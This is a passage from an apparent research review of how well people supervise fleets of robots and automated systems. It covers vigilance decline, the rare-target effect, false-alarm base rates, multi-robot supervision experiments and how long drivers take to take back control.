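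Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter cut-off for reporting one (a very large standardised difference of 1.8), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker. In most of the experiments, 2 to 5 per cent of images contained a target. Many robot faults are far rarer, and the shift grew as the gap between rare and common targets widened.

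People also search less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer of the objects in each image when targets were rare, and answered sooner that there was no target. A supervisor with a dozen camera feeds could likewise glance at only a few and move on.

Feedback after every image makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because people mostly learn that they were right to answer "no target", which confirms that targets are rare. Mackworth found that feedback helps, but he was measuring the decline during a watch, so the two findings don't conflict. A company that tells supervisors each time they were right to leave a robot alone may make them less likely to intervene.

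The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms. A fleet operator could imitate this by staging faults, but supervisors would then stop more healthy robots.

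Mind-wandering may explain much of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for some participants and 50 per cent for others. A quarter of the searches were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind-wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has some direct effect. Their data depend on people reporting their own thoughts, and a target that appears in one display out of ten is not very rare.

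### Rival explanations

One explanation for the vigilance decrement is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. If so, the decline should be steeper when the task is harder or the person is short of sleep, and there is evidence for both. The nature of the resource is less clear. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, point out that the brain uses almost the same energy during a task as at rest. The brain is therefore probably not running out of energy.

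Other researchers think the problem is *underload*, in which the person has too little to do, gets bored and starts thinking about something else. If so, people should do worse on easier tasks and better on more varied ones, and their minds should wander more over time. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence for all three predictions as well.

A related idea is that *arousal*, the body's general state of activation, falls during a monotonous task. If so, people should become slower to respond even to obvious signals, and stimulants should help. Caffeine has reduced the decrement in laboratory animals, including jumping spiders. Performance may be best at a middle level of arousal, which could explain why very hard and very easy tasks both seem to impair it. In one experiment, performance declined under high and low mental load but not medium load, although this result does not always replicate.

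The disagreement matters to companies because depletion suggests giving supervisors less to do, while underload suggests giving them more. Supervising a quiet fleet of reliable robots looks like underload, while watching many busy camera feeds looks more like overload, and the same supervisor could face both in one shift. A newer theory combines the explanations. It holds that people's mental resources stay constant, but people gradually lose the control needed to keep those resources on the task, so more of them go to mind-wandering.

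### Watching a machine that usually works

People who watch over an automated system can also become complacent. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in when the system missed a problem. They caught well under half of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, but most of them when its reliability kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

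The last result suggests that complacency is partly a decision about how to divide time. A person with three tasks neglects the one that seems to be going well, which is reasonable until the automation fails. A warehouse manager who reads dashboards while dealing with breakdowns and staff is in much the same position.

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory each spent two sessions of about 50 minutes supervising a simulated drone as its autopilot steered around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong way past 27 of the 67 groups of obstacles in one session and 5 of the 67 in the other. About every two minutes, a second screen displayed a question about what the volunteer had been thinking.

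The volunteers trusted the better autopilot more, but their minds wandered equally often in both sessions. Their minds wandered more as time passed, with thoughts unrelated to the task rising from 30 per cent of the answers in the first ten minutes to 47 per cent in the last ten. The volunteers still caught most of the errors, averaging 4.6 out of 5 with the better autopilot and 23.4 out of 27 with the worse one. (The paper swaps these two averages, but only this order fits the number of errors in each session.) An orange circle that appeared on the screen before a collision probably helped them.

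This is evidence against the idea that trust causes mind-wandering, but it is weak evidence against complacency. The experiment had only 16 volunteers, all new to the task, and complacency may take much longer than 50 minutes to develop. Even the better autopilot made a mistake about once every ten minutes, and a supervisor whose robots failed that often would have no reason to become complacent.

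Partially automated driving is closer to real supervision, because the driver has to watch both the road and the car. McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 papers on drivers' vigilance, each with 10 to 184 participants, and left out experiments in which drivers had a second task. Drivers generally responded to emergencies more slowly after a longer period of automated driving, and more slowly than people driving by hand. In one simulator experiment, 184 people drove for 35 minutes, and those who could use the automation became less engaged with the task than those who could not.

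All but two of the papers used simulators, and no drive lasted more than an hour. Nine papers included an experiment with only one emergency per drive. That makes the event suitably rare, but researchers have to compare different drives to see any decline over time. Slower responses are only part of the danger, since a driver who looks away may not respond at all, as in the fatal crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

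Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of a long session from that of a long wait. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes with a short break in the middle. The autopilot made 154 significant changes to the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading or flaps, 8 to 92 seconds apart. The volunteers had to notice each change and judge whether it was in the same direction as the previous one.

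Participants responded more slowly after longer waits, but no less accurately. They also moved their eyes less and looked at each spot for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, a sign of declining alertness, but their responses did not get slower. Even a fresh supervisor may therefore respond more slowly after a minute and a half with nothing to do.

The accuracy result leaves out about 10 per cent of the changes, because the volunteers gave no answer to them. Faults that get no response are the ones a robot company should worry about most. The researchers also tried to predict from eye movements whether the next response would be slow or fast. They were right at most 56 per cent of the time, which is too close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing for a company to use in deciding when a supervisor needs a break.

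### Alarms that are usually wrong

If people are bad at noticing rare faults, software could watch the robots instead and sound an alarm. Suppose that 1 check in 1,000 involves a real fault. The alarm sounds for 99 per cent of faults, and it also sounds by mistake in 1 per cent of normal checks. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 involve a fault, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. The other 99,900 checks are normal, and the alarm sounds for 999 of those. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

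$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

A seemingly accurate alarm is wrong ten times out of eleven because normal checks far outnumber faults. The share of false alarms rises as robots become more reliable. If only 1 check in 10,000 involves a fault, about 1 alarm in 100 is correct. In a warehouse with 3,000 robots, checking each robot once an hour at the original fault rate would produce about 33 alarms an hour, 30 of them false. Handling them at one minute each would take more than half of a supervisor's time.

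Signal detection theory applies to alarms as well as people, so raising the alarm's cut-off reduces false alarms but also makes the software miss more faults. If the software is no better at distinguishing faults from normal operation, reducing false alarms to 0.1 per cent of normal checks lowers the share of faults it catches from 99 per cent to about 94 per cent, so it misses six times as many. Just under half of the alarms would then be right. These figures assume bell curves, as in the video example.

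People respond less often to alarms they have learned are unreliable. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time while they worked on another task. Most people responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. If supervisors did this with alarms that are right 9 per cent of the time, and could not tell true alarms from false ones, they would ignore about ten out of eleven real faults. However, 9 per cent is well below the range the experiment tested, and many supervisors could quickly check a camera before deciding whether to respond.

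Checking alarms is also tedious, and it can still require vigilance. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network-security analysts who must stay attentive for long periods while they investigate large numbers of alerts, most of them false.

The alarm in the example is still useful. It raises the share of real faults among the cases the supervisor examines from 0.1 to 9 per cent, which should make each one easier to catch. Faults that don't set off the alarm are harder to find, because only one of the 98,902 checks without an alarm involves a fault. A company that also expects its supervisors to catch that one is asking them to find a target about a hundred times rarer than the original faults, in robots that the software has just passed as healthy.

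### Dull experiments and real jobs

Hancock, in *In search of vigilance* (2013), argues that psychologists create the vigilance decrement by making people watch something dull that they have not chosen to watch. Some evidence supports this. People do better when they control the pace of a task, and rewards improve their performance, though only briefly. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study that found no fall in sensitivity over time among people reading mammograms, where a missed cancer matters a great deal.

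The laboratory tasks are also unrealistic in the other direction, because their signals are much more common than most serious faults. A clock test in *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* had 32 double jumps in about 33 minutes, while a robot supervisor might wait months for a particular kind of failure. Experiments that simulate long shifts of robot supervision are more realistic.

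Hemmerich and colleagues reply to Hancock that performance also declines in realistic automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. The evidence from studies of air traffic controllers is more mixed. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, asked professional controllers to supervise 45 minutes of mostly automated traffic in a simulator. The controllers' brain activity changed in much the same way as that of students losing vigilance in a laboratory test. This suggests that professionals are affected too, but a change in brain activity does not show that a controller would miss an aircraft.

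Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, measured 38 working controllers before and after their shifts. Physical signs of arousal fell, but the controllers as a group did no worse on a reaction-time test. The change in the combined physical measure was not statistically significant, so this evidence is only preliminary. The test also took place outside the job, and people may be able to concentrate for a few minutes after a shift even if their attention drifted during it.

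The evidence that professionals miss rare targets is stronger. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Experience and high stakes don't seem to protect people from it. Rest breaks can counter a decline during a shift, but they may do little for a supervisor who is awake but has not seen a particular fault for a year.

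## Experiments with one person supervising several robots

A person supervising several robots must decide how to divide attention among them, whereas a person taking a clock test watches one display for one kind of signal. The supervisor may also have nothing to do for an hour and then too much. Researchers have recreated both the idle and the overloaded periods, mostly in simulators and sometimes with real robots outdoors.

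### Hours with little to do

Mary Cummings, who had earlier added waiting times to the fan-out formula, ran a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles that needed very little from them. In the first of two similar experiments, which Hart reported in 2010, participants on average ignored the screen for 44 per cent of the time, gave it their full attention for 34 per cent, and divided their attention between it and something else for the rest.

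Participants who stayed attentive generally performed better, and the best performer ignored the screen for only about 10 per cent of the session. The runner-up scored nearly as well despite ignoring it for about 45 per cent, close to the average for all participants, but switched between the vehicles and other activities in a regular cycle. Perhaps people don't have to watch a quiet fleet constantly, as long as they keep returning to it.

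Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested whether a sound could get other people to behave like the runner-up. Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days. The vehicles searched for targets, and the students chose where to search and had the hostile ones destroyed. Each session had only six targets, one every 40 minutes on average. The students sat in groups of three, could talk to each other, and had snacks, books, phones and laptops. In one session, they also heard doorbell-like chimes through their headphones, at a rate that varied in a repeating cycle.

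The work that the vehicles required would have taken 2.1 per cent of the session, or about five minutes. The students were busy for 14.6 per cent, or 35 minutes, because they gave many unnecessary commands, such as changing a search area. A company that measured its supervisors' workload by counting commands could therefore greatly overestimate how much help its robots need.

The chimes made no significant difference to the students' scores or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. The chimes followed a fixed schedule and carried no information about the vehicles, and some students found it confusing to hear a call for attention when they were already working. Mkrtchyan and colleagues still think such alerts could help people who are easily distracted. They cite the most distracted student, who scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them.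 However, his own score was lower with the chimes, and he beat the average only because the other students' scores fell further. The session with the chimes was also his first, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

The students in the second experiment ignored the screen for only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the first experiment. They were less prone to boredom than the general population, according to a questionnaire, and the best performer stood to win a $250 gift card. But boredom scores did not predict performance within the group, and the best and worst performers had the same boredom score. The students paid less attention in their second session, and several explained that they had learned how little watching the task required.

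### Interruptions

Supervisors of busier fleets have to stop watching to deal with other things. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, studied this at the University of Waterloo with 39 people who had never used a robot monitoring display. The participants watched recorded video from Jackal robots, small wheeled vehicles, driving inside a building. About half watched four robots and the others watched nine. They had to report any robot that stopped, circled on the spot or kept turning from side to side.

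Each person did this for two minutes without interruptions, two minutes with interruptions to answer questions about a robot that might be faulty, and two minutes with interruptions to copy out a message to a colleague. With four robots, most people reported more than 70 per cent of the faults. With nine, they reported a smaller share and took longer. Neither kind of interruption significantly affected detection or response time. Both made the work feel harder, especially the messages, and people found it more difficult to return to monitoring after a message than after questions about a robot.

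Interruptions can still delay help for a robot. If a robot failed while someone was typing a message, the researchers started timing the response only when that person returned to the monitoring screen. This is a fair way to measure how quickly people resume the task, but it leaves out the time before they returned, when a real robot would have been stuck. Intervention latency would include that time.

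The faults were also easy to recognise from a few seconds of video. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that interruptions had no effect on performance because people did not need to remember what each robot had been doing. An interruption would probably matter more if the fault were gradual, such as a robot slowing down over ten minutes.

### Software that chooses the next robot

People often divide their attention badly when they have too many robots. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to collect objects from a building. They had eight minutes and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Participants could have left the extra robots unused, but only three did. Many of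 the others sent too many robots in and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

The researchers used these results to build a model of the task and calculate which robot a person should attend to at each moment. The model predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they attended to the robots in the calculated order. Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the display. They chose the next robot themselves in the first, saw the recommended robots highlighted in the second, and had the software choose for them in the third.

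The scores did not differ significantly, though the average was lowest when the software chose the robot. Each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer in that case than when people chose for themselves, apparently because they had to work out what was happening to a robot they hadn't picked. The model had used a fixed interaction time, as the basic fan-out formula does. When the researchers put the longer times into the model, its predictions matched the results.

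An even smaller change had already made the model's original predictions inaccurate. Between the two experiments, the laboratory upgraded a computer and the mouse wheel became more sensitive, which cut the time for one part of the task from 20 seconds to 15. A model of a working fleet would need new measurements after every comparable change to the fleet's software or equipment.

Two-thirds of the participants liked the highlighted recommendations best, and two-thirds liked the automatic choice least, although it reduced their mental workload. People picked a recommended robot only modestly more often when they could see the highlighting (about 60 per cent of the time) than when they couldn't (about 50 per cent). Several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed.

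*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reports that some forms of guidance made performance worse. In each of its two experiments, 30 participants used simulated robots to search an office building for victims in 15-minute sessions. They also had to rescue robots that failed.

In the first experiment, each person supervised six robots. Without alarms, people took a total of 1,210 seconds per session to turn to the failed robots. A panel listing every failed robot reduced this to 933 seconds. When the software showed only the oldest alarm until the person had dealt with it, the total was 1,120 seconds, which was not reliably better than having no alarms. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order in which people handled them should not have mattered.

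The second experiment used eight robots, and some failures took longer to fix than others. One version of the software showed only the failure that was quickest to fix. In queueing theory, this rule completes the most jobs, and it resembles the rule that reduced lost time in Mau's simulations.

| What the supervisor saw | Failures fixed | False victim reports | Victims overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
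| All alarms | 17.8 | 1.1 | 15 |
| Quickest repair only | 17.0 | 1.2 | 13 |
| Oldest alarm only | 15.7 | 2.0 | 11 |

Showing only the alarm with the quickest repair was no better than letting people choose from all the alarms, and showing only the oldest alarm led to fewer repairs and more false reports. But people who saw all the alarms overlooked more victims and felt more frustrated, perhaps because they gave more attention to choosing and repairing robots. People found about the same number of victims in all three versions. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people lose situation awareness when software moves them to a robot they didn't choose, or that they resist an order that conflicts with their own plans.

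The safest conclusion for a fleet operator is that software should show supervisors every request and suggest which to handle first, without enforcing that order. Enforcement would be easier to justify if supervisors often left urgent requests waiting, but neither experiment tested whether they do.

### One supervisor or a team

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of studies in a simulated control room, each with three to ten experienced military operators. In the first, which covered only monitoring, five operators checked the condition of five drones by comparing 13 readings per drone with a paper list. They took an average of 13 minutes to find the source of a fault, and said they couldn't imagine handling a sixth drone.

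The researchers then put the readings for all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal values. Operators now noticed faults in about five seconds on average, and did equally well with ten drones. After further changes to the display, they could monitor 15 to 17. One of these changes, an alert for drones that left their route, cut the time to notice a departure from three minutes to five seconds. The same five operators tested every version, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

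A later change gave operators graphs of each reading over time. They then found the source of a fault within five minutes in 95 per cent of cases, but could manage only ten drones because they spent more time investigating. They had managed more drones before partly because they left faults undiagnosed. A claim that one person can supervise 15 robots therefore means little unless we know what the person does after noticing a fault.

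Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could monitor up to 15 drones but control no more than three. When ten operators each tried to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, seven gave up before the four-minute exercises ended. Operators could manage two drones when both followed the same vehicle and the second automatically positioned itself relative to the first. They then kept the vehicle locked in view for 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent with one drone.

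A later experiment compared single operators with teams that had one person per drone. Both had to watch a building and report vehicles entering and leaving.

| Drones and operators | Departing vehicles missed | Vehicles reported more than once | Time for the mission to stabilise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones, one operator | 2% | 5% | 6 minutes |
| Two drones, one operator with extra software | 3% | 5% | 2 minutes |
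| Two drones, team of two | 2% | 15% | 10 minutes |
| Three drones, one operator with extra software | 3% | 8% | 3.5 minutes |
| Three drones, team of three | 1% | 25% | 13 minutes |

The team of three missed fewer vehicles than one person did, but often reported the same vehicle twice and took much longer to get organised. With four drones, single operators felt lost and some ignored one of the video feeds, while teams of four spent much of their time talking. The formulas for pooling supervisors leave out these coordination problems because they assume each request goes to exactly one person. This assumption is realistic when software assigns the requests, but not when several people watch the same robots and any of them may act.

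Doing two kinds of work at once can be harder than watching more robots. In another of the studies, a slow ground vehicle patrolled a border fence. When one person drove it remotely and another looked for hazards on the fence, the pairs missed 2 per cent of the hazards and took 3 seconds to identify one. A person who did both jobs missed 5 per cent and took 9 seconds. When the same people watched the cameras of five vehicles but drove none, they missed 3 per cent and took 4.5 seconds.

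Only three people did the combined job, so the figures are rough, but the result supports Dahiya and colleagues' suggestion that companies could have some people monitor robots and others correct faults. The drawback is that whoever corrects a fault has not been watching and must first work out what happened.

Adding a second supervisor doesn't necessarily get much more done. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs. Half of them supervised six simulated robots that looked for bombs, and the other half also supervised eight that cleared mines. In 20 minutes with six robots, people working alone found an average of 5 bombs and pairs found about 7. With 14 robots, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5. Many of the mines were near the entrances to buildings, and once these were cleared, the rest were harder to find.

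The main benefit of a second person was spare capacity. With 14 robots, each member of a pair answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. In a company, this spare capacity could be valuable when many robots need help at once, even if it adds little output on a normal day.

Pairs found more mines when one member controlled most of the mine-clearing robots (a correlation of 0.89). Whetten and colleagues see this as evidence that specialisation helps. However, they measured specialisation by the difference in the number of these robots that each partner controlled, so a pair that hardly used them would have had a small difference and also found few mines. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how many robots the pair used. The researchers found no such correlation for bombs.

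### Field trials

In 2021, one person commanded more than 100 robots in the final field exercise of OFFSET. In this programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested swarms of small drones and ground vehicles at military training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Another team in the programme used the same exercise to investigate whether one operator could command more than 150 robots (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

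Two trained commanders took turns on the team that Adams and colleagues studied. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site, and usually gave orders to groups of robots, such as to inspect the outside of a building. Software then chose nearby robots with the right cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could swap with others automatically. The team also prepared mission plans in advance, so the commander could start many of these actions together. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

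The researchers continuously estimated the commanders' workload from sensor data, such as physiological signals, and a model of how much they had to look at. They classed 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that workload crossed the threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time". The commanders still completed their missions.

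A few minutes of overload would matter more if a robot needed help within seconds. The workload estimates also don't measure whether a commander overlooked a robot in trouble. Some swarms included simulated vehicles, which the commander directed like real ones but which may fail differently. The real robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each, so losing one was relatively cheap.

OFFSET is good evidence that group commands let one person direct a large swarm, which fits Perkins's finding that people need such commands at this scale. It is much weaker evidence that one person can keep track of 100 separate robots. The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* reported that Adams called the work a first step and not "a final solution".

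*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller field trial of what a supervisor adds to robots that can already work alone. The researchers analysed 16 search missions based on a DARPA competition, including four hour-long runs in Australian caves. In those four runs, the operators drove the robots remotely for less than nine minutes in total. All four earned the same score, so the researchers wondered whether the operators were needed.

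The experiment consisted of 12 half-hour runs at a site in Brisbane, usually with three ground robots. Each course contained 16 objects to find, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin. The two operators each had about 100 hours of experience. In six runs, they could redirect or drive the robots whenever they wanted. In the other six, the robots explored without help, and the operators could only check the robots' reports of possible objects.

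With the operators' help, the robots found 90 of the 96 objects, compared with 81 when they explored alone. They also covered 11 per cent more ground. There were two safety-related incidents with help and three without, too few to compare. On one course, an operator got a robot past a narrow gap that held up the robots working alone. On other courses, the robots did just as well without help.

Some of the nine extra objects may have come from better reporting rather than better searching. In the runs without help, the researchers did not let operators correct a report that gave the wrong object or location. One operator said he had earned at least one point in a helped run by working out where an object really was.

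Operators were slower to handle the robots' reports when they could also control the robots. They took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a report, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots were on their own. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Controlling the robots may have taken attention away from the reports. However, each operator did the run with control first and then the run without it on the same course, so he had already seen many of the objects by the second run. The researchers also had not asked the operators to be quick.

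Interviews after the runs suggest that operators' trust and mood, as well as the robots' behaviour, affect whether they intervene. Both operators said that watching the robots succeed without help had made them more willing to let the robots work alone in future. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who didn't trust the robots had taken over, made them roll over and damaged them. The other said he felt more inclined to intervene on a day when he was in a bad mood.

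One operator also said he could not tell that a robot's motor had failed until he checked on that robot and saw that it hadn't moved, and he wanted an alert. Even an expert supervising only three robots could therefore miss a fault that did not produce a request.

### What draws a supervisor's attention

One of the search operators submitted some reports late because he was distracted by "robots doing cool things". Zhou and colleagues studied such distractions with Attune, a tool that records a person's eye movements while they watch robots. Afterwards, the person watches replays of some of the moments when they looked from one camera view to another and explains why they did. A language model then groups the explanations into a profile of what tends to attract that person's attention.

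Twelve people with no experience of the tool each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, with three camera views of each. The robots worked in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person. For each type of robot activity, the researchers calculated an attraction score:

$$\text{attraction} = \frac{\text{share of gaze shifts to the other robot that arrived during the activity}}{\text{share of time spent on the activity}}$$

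If a robot spent 10 per cent of its time gripping things but attracted 20 per cent of the gaze shifts while doing so, gripping would have a score of 2. A score of 1 means that the activity's share of gaze shifts matched its share of the robot's time.

Precise arm movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. This could be a problem for continuous monitoring, because many failed robots stand still. One participant got bored when a robot was stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. The participants were not looking for faults, and a trained supervisor might become suspicious of a robot that isn't moving. However, a display that marks robots when they have stopped for too long would not depend on the supervisor becoming suspicious.

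The study also measured agreement between people on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Agreement about which actions attracted attention was 0.24 across all 12 people, but between 0.54 and 0.70 among people who watched the same type of scene. Agreement about lower-level movements, such as raising an arm, was 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

What people looked at seems to depend strongly on the setting and somewhat on the individual. The MIT experiments had already found large differences in how much people watched. Attune suggests reasons for these differences, such as wanting to check on the other robot or noticing an unexpected object. If the differences are stable, a company could adjust each supervisor's display to draw attention to what that person tends to miss.

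It is too early to use profiles of individual supervisors. Each participant watched a different pair of videos, and all had to talk aloud to the robots, which some did constantly and others only when they saw a problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found lasting personal habits. The reasons participants gave may also be unreliable, because they gave them after the event. One participant couldn't tell whether the tool had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Recording the same people on several days would be a better test of whether their profiles are stable. Some participants had privacy concerns, and an employer could misuse such profiles for surveillance.

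### From short sessions to working shifts

Faults are far more common in most of these experiments than in real workplaces. Each robot in the Waterloo videos was faulty about 30 per cent of the time, so someone watching nine robots saw between two and three faulty ones on average. In the warehouse example used to calculate fan-out, a robot needs help only about 1 per cent of the time. The border patrol exercise had 100 events in an hour. Even the quiet MIT sessions had a target every 40 minutes, while a warehouse technician might see a particular fault once in three years.

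Researchers make faults so common because experiments with rare faults would take too long. To test whether a new display reduces the share of missed faults from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, they would need more than 400 faults with each display by the usual statistical standards. With one fault per four-hour session, that is over 1,600 hours of watching for each display. They could get the same number in a few hours by making faults frequent, but people miss a larger share of rare events than of common ones.

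The participants also differ from ordinary supervisors. Many were students or other novices with less than an hour of training, who would probably improve with practice. The OFFSET commanders and the search operators, however, came from the teams that had developed the robots, so they knew the robots' weaknesses better than a newly hired supervisor would. Frequent faults in the experiments probably make participants look more attentive than supervisors at work, but inexperience makes novices look less capable. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a limit such as 15 monitored drones or six simulated robots could be too high or too low for a real fleet.

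Comparisons between two displays or two ways of organising the work are more reliable, because the unrealistic conditions affect both. The results can still change with experience. People who dislike having software choose the next robot in a 15-minute session may get used to it after a month, or find ways around it. Attention fell between the two sessions at MIT, and a longer trial could also show whether it keeps falling after the second day. Most sessions in these experiments lasted an hour or less, too short to test either possibility.

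## Measurements of how long an intervention takes

Published figures for how long people take to intervene range from under a second to several minutes, largely because researchers have timed different things. *Time to first response* ends when the person does anything, such as touching a brake. *Time to understanding* ends when the person knows what is happening around the robot. *Time to solution* ends when the robot is working properly again. Only time to solution can cover all of intervention latency. People can grab the controls before they understand what is wrong, so a fast first response doesn't mean the rest of the intervention went well.

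### Drivers taking back control

Most of the data come from drivers of automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. In each experiment, a car drove itself until it asked the driver to take over or something dangerous happened. Researchers then timed how long the driver took to first respond by braking, steering or pressing a button. In several of the experiments, turning the steering wheel by two degrees counted as a response.

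The experiments produced 520 average times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation describes the spread between averages, and individual drivers' times vary more. The lowest average was 0.69 seconds and the highest was 19.79 seconds, in a case where the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

The time available was one of the strongest influences on how long drivers took to intervene. In experiments that compared a long warning with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and sits up properly before intervening.

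Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, while looking at something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay may therefore come from putting the device down and moving the hands to the wheel. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover. Age had no consistent effect, even though one experiment compared groups with average ages of 23 and 67.

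Zhang and colleagues also estimated these effects together in a statistical model. The model predicts the logarithm of the take-over time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The baseline is an urgent situation in which the driver is looking at something without holding it, hears an alert and has no other traffic to consider.

| Situation | Multiplies the time by | Predicted average |
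|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2.15 seconds |
| Low urgency | 1.59 | 3.43 seconds |
| Device in the hand | 1.26 | 2.71 seconds |
| Alert without sound | 1.24 | 2.66 seconds |
| Other road users to consider | 1.20 | 2.58 seconds |
| All four changes together | 2.98 | 6.4 seconds |

The last row multiplies the four effects, so it is only right if they combine as the model assumes.

A fast response is often a poor one. In some of the experiments, people who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Response times also tend to be short in emergencies, because people hurry. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low take-over time, and recommend giving drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

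The averages probably underestimate how long drivers take to respond in real driving. They leave out drivers who never responded, and in 92 of the 129 experiments each person went through several conditions, so many participants had practised. Only five experiments used a real car. On the other hand, people may hurry less in a simulator because they are in no danger. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much warning is safe, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

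### From responding to understanding

The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes British experiments on what drivers understand when they take over. In simulators at two universities, 97 people each made eight motorway trips. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while the person watched a film, played Tetris, read a magazine, did a puzzle, sipped water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. It then signalled the person to take over, either because roadworks meant they needed to slow down or because congestion had cleared and they needed to speed up.

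Some people took longer to take over than the 10 seconds allowed by the rules for automated lane-keeping systems. Even putting the lid back on a pen could interfere. People using a phone often took over quickly but carried on with their film or game while driving. Hardly anyone checked the mirrors after the takeover request. Most looked at the road and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's display for an explanation.

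The two universities also ended their timing at different points. At one, the person took over by using the wheel or pedals, while at the other, the person had to say "Ready to drive" and a researcher then handed over control. The spoken method comes closer to measuring whether people think they are ready, although they may be wrong.

According to the Department for Transport, earlier studies found that situation awareness takes between 3 and 20 seconds. People perceive basic features of a scene quickly but take longer to work out what will happen next. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) report about 7 seconds for drivers who have been looking at something else. If such a driver took over after the average of 2.7 seconds, they would control the car for more than four seconds before regaining a proper picture of the traffic. Steadying the car completely may take up to 40 seconds.

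These results suggest that a company should ask its supervisors to do more than acknowledge alerts quickly. A supervisor who clicks on a robot's request after two seconds may not yet know which way the robot is facing.

### Joining a scene from a distance

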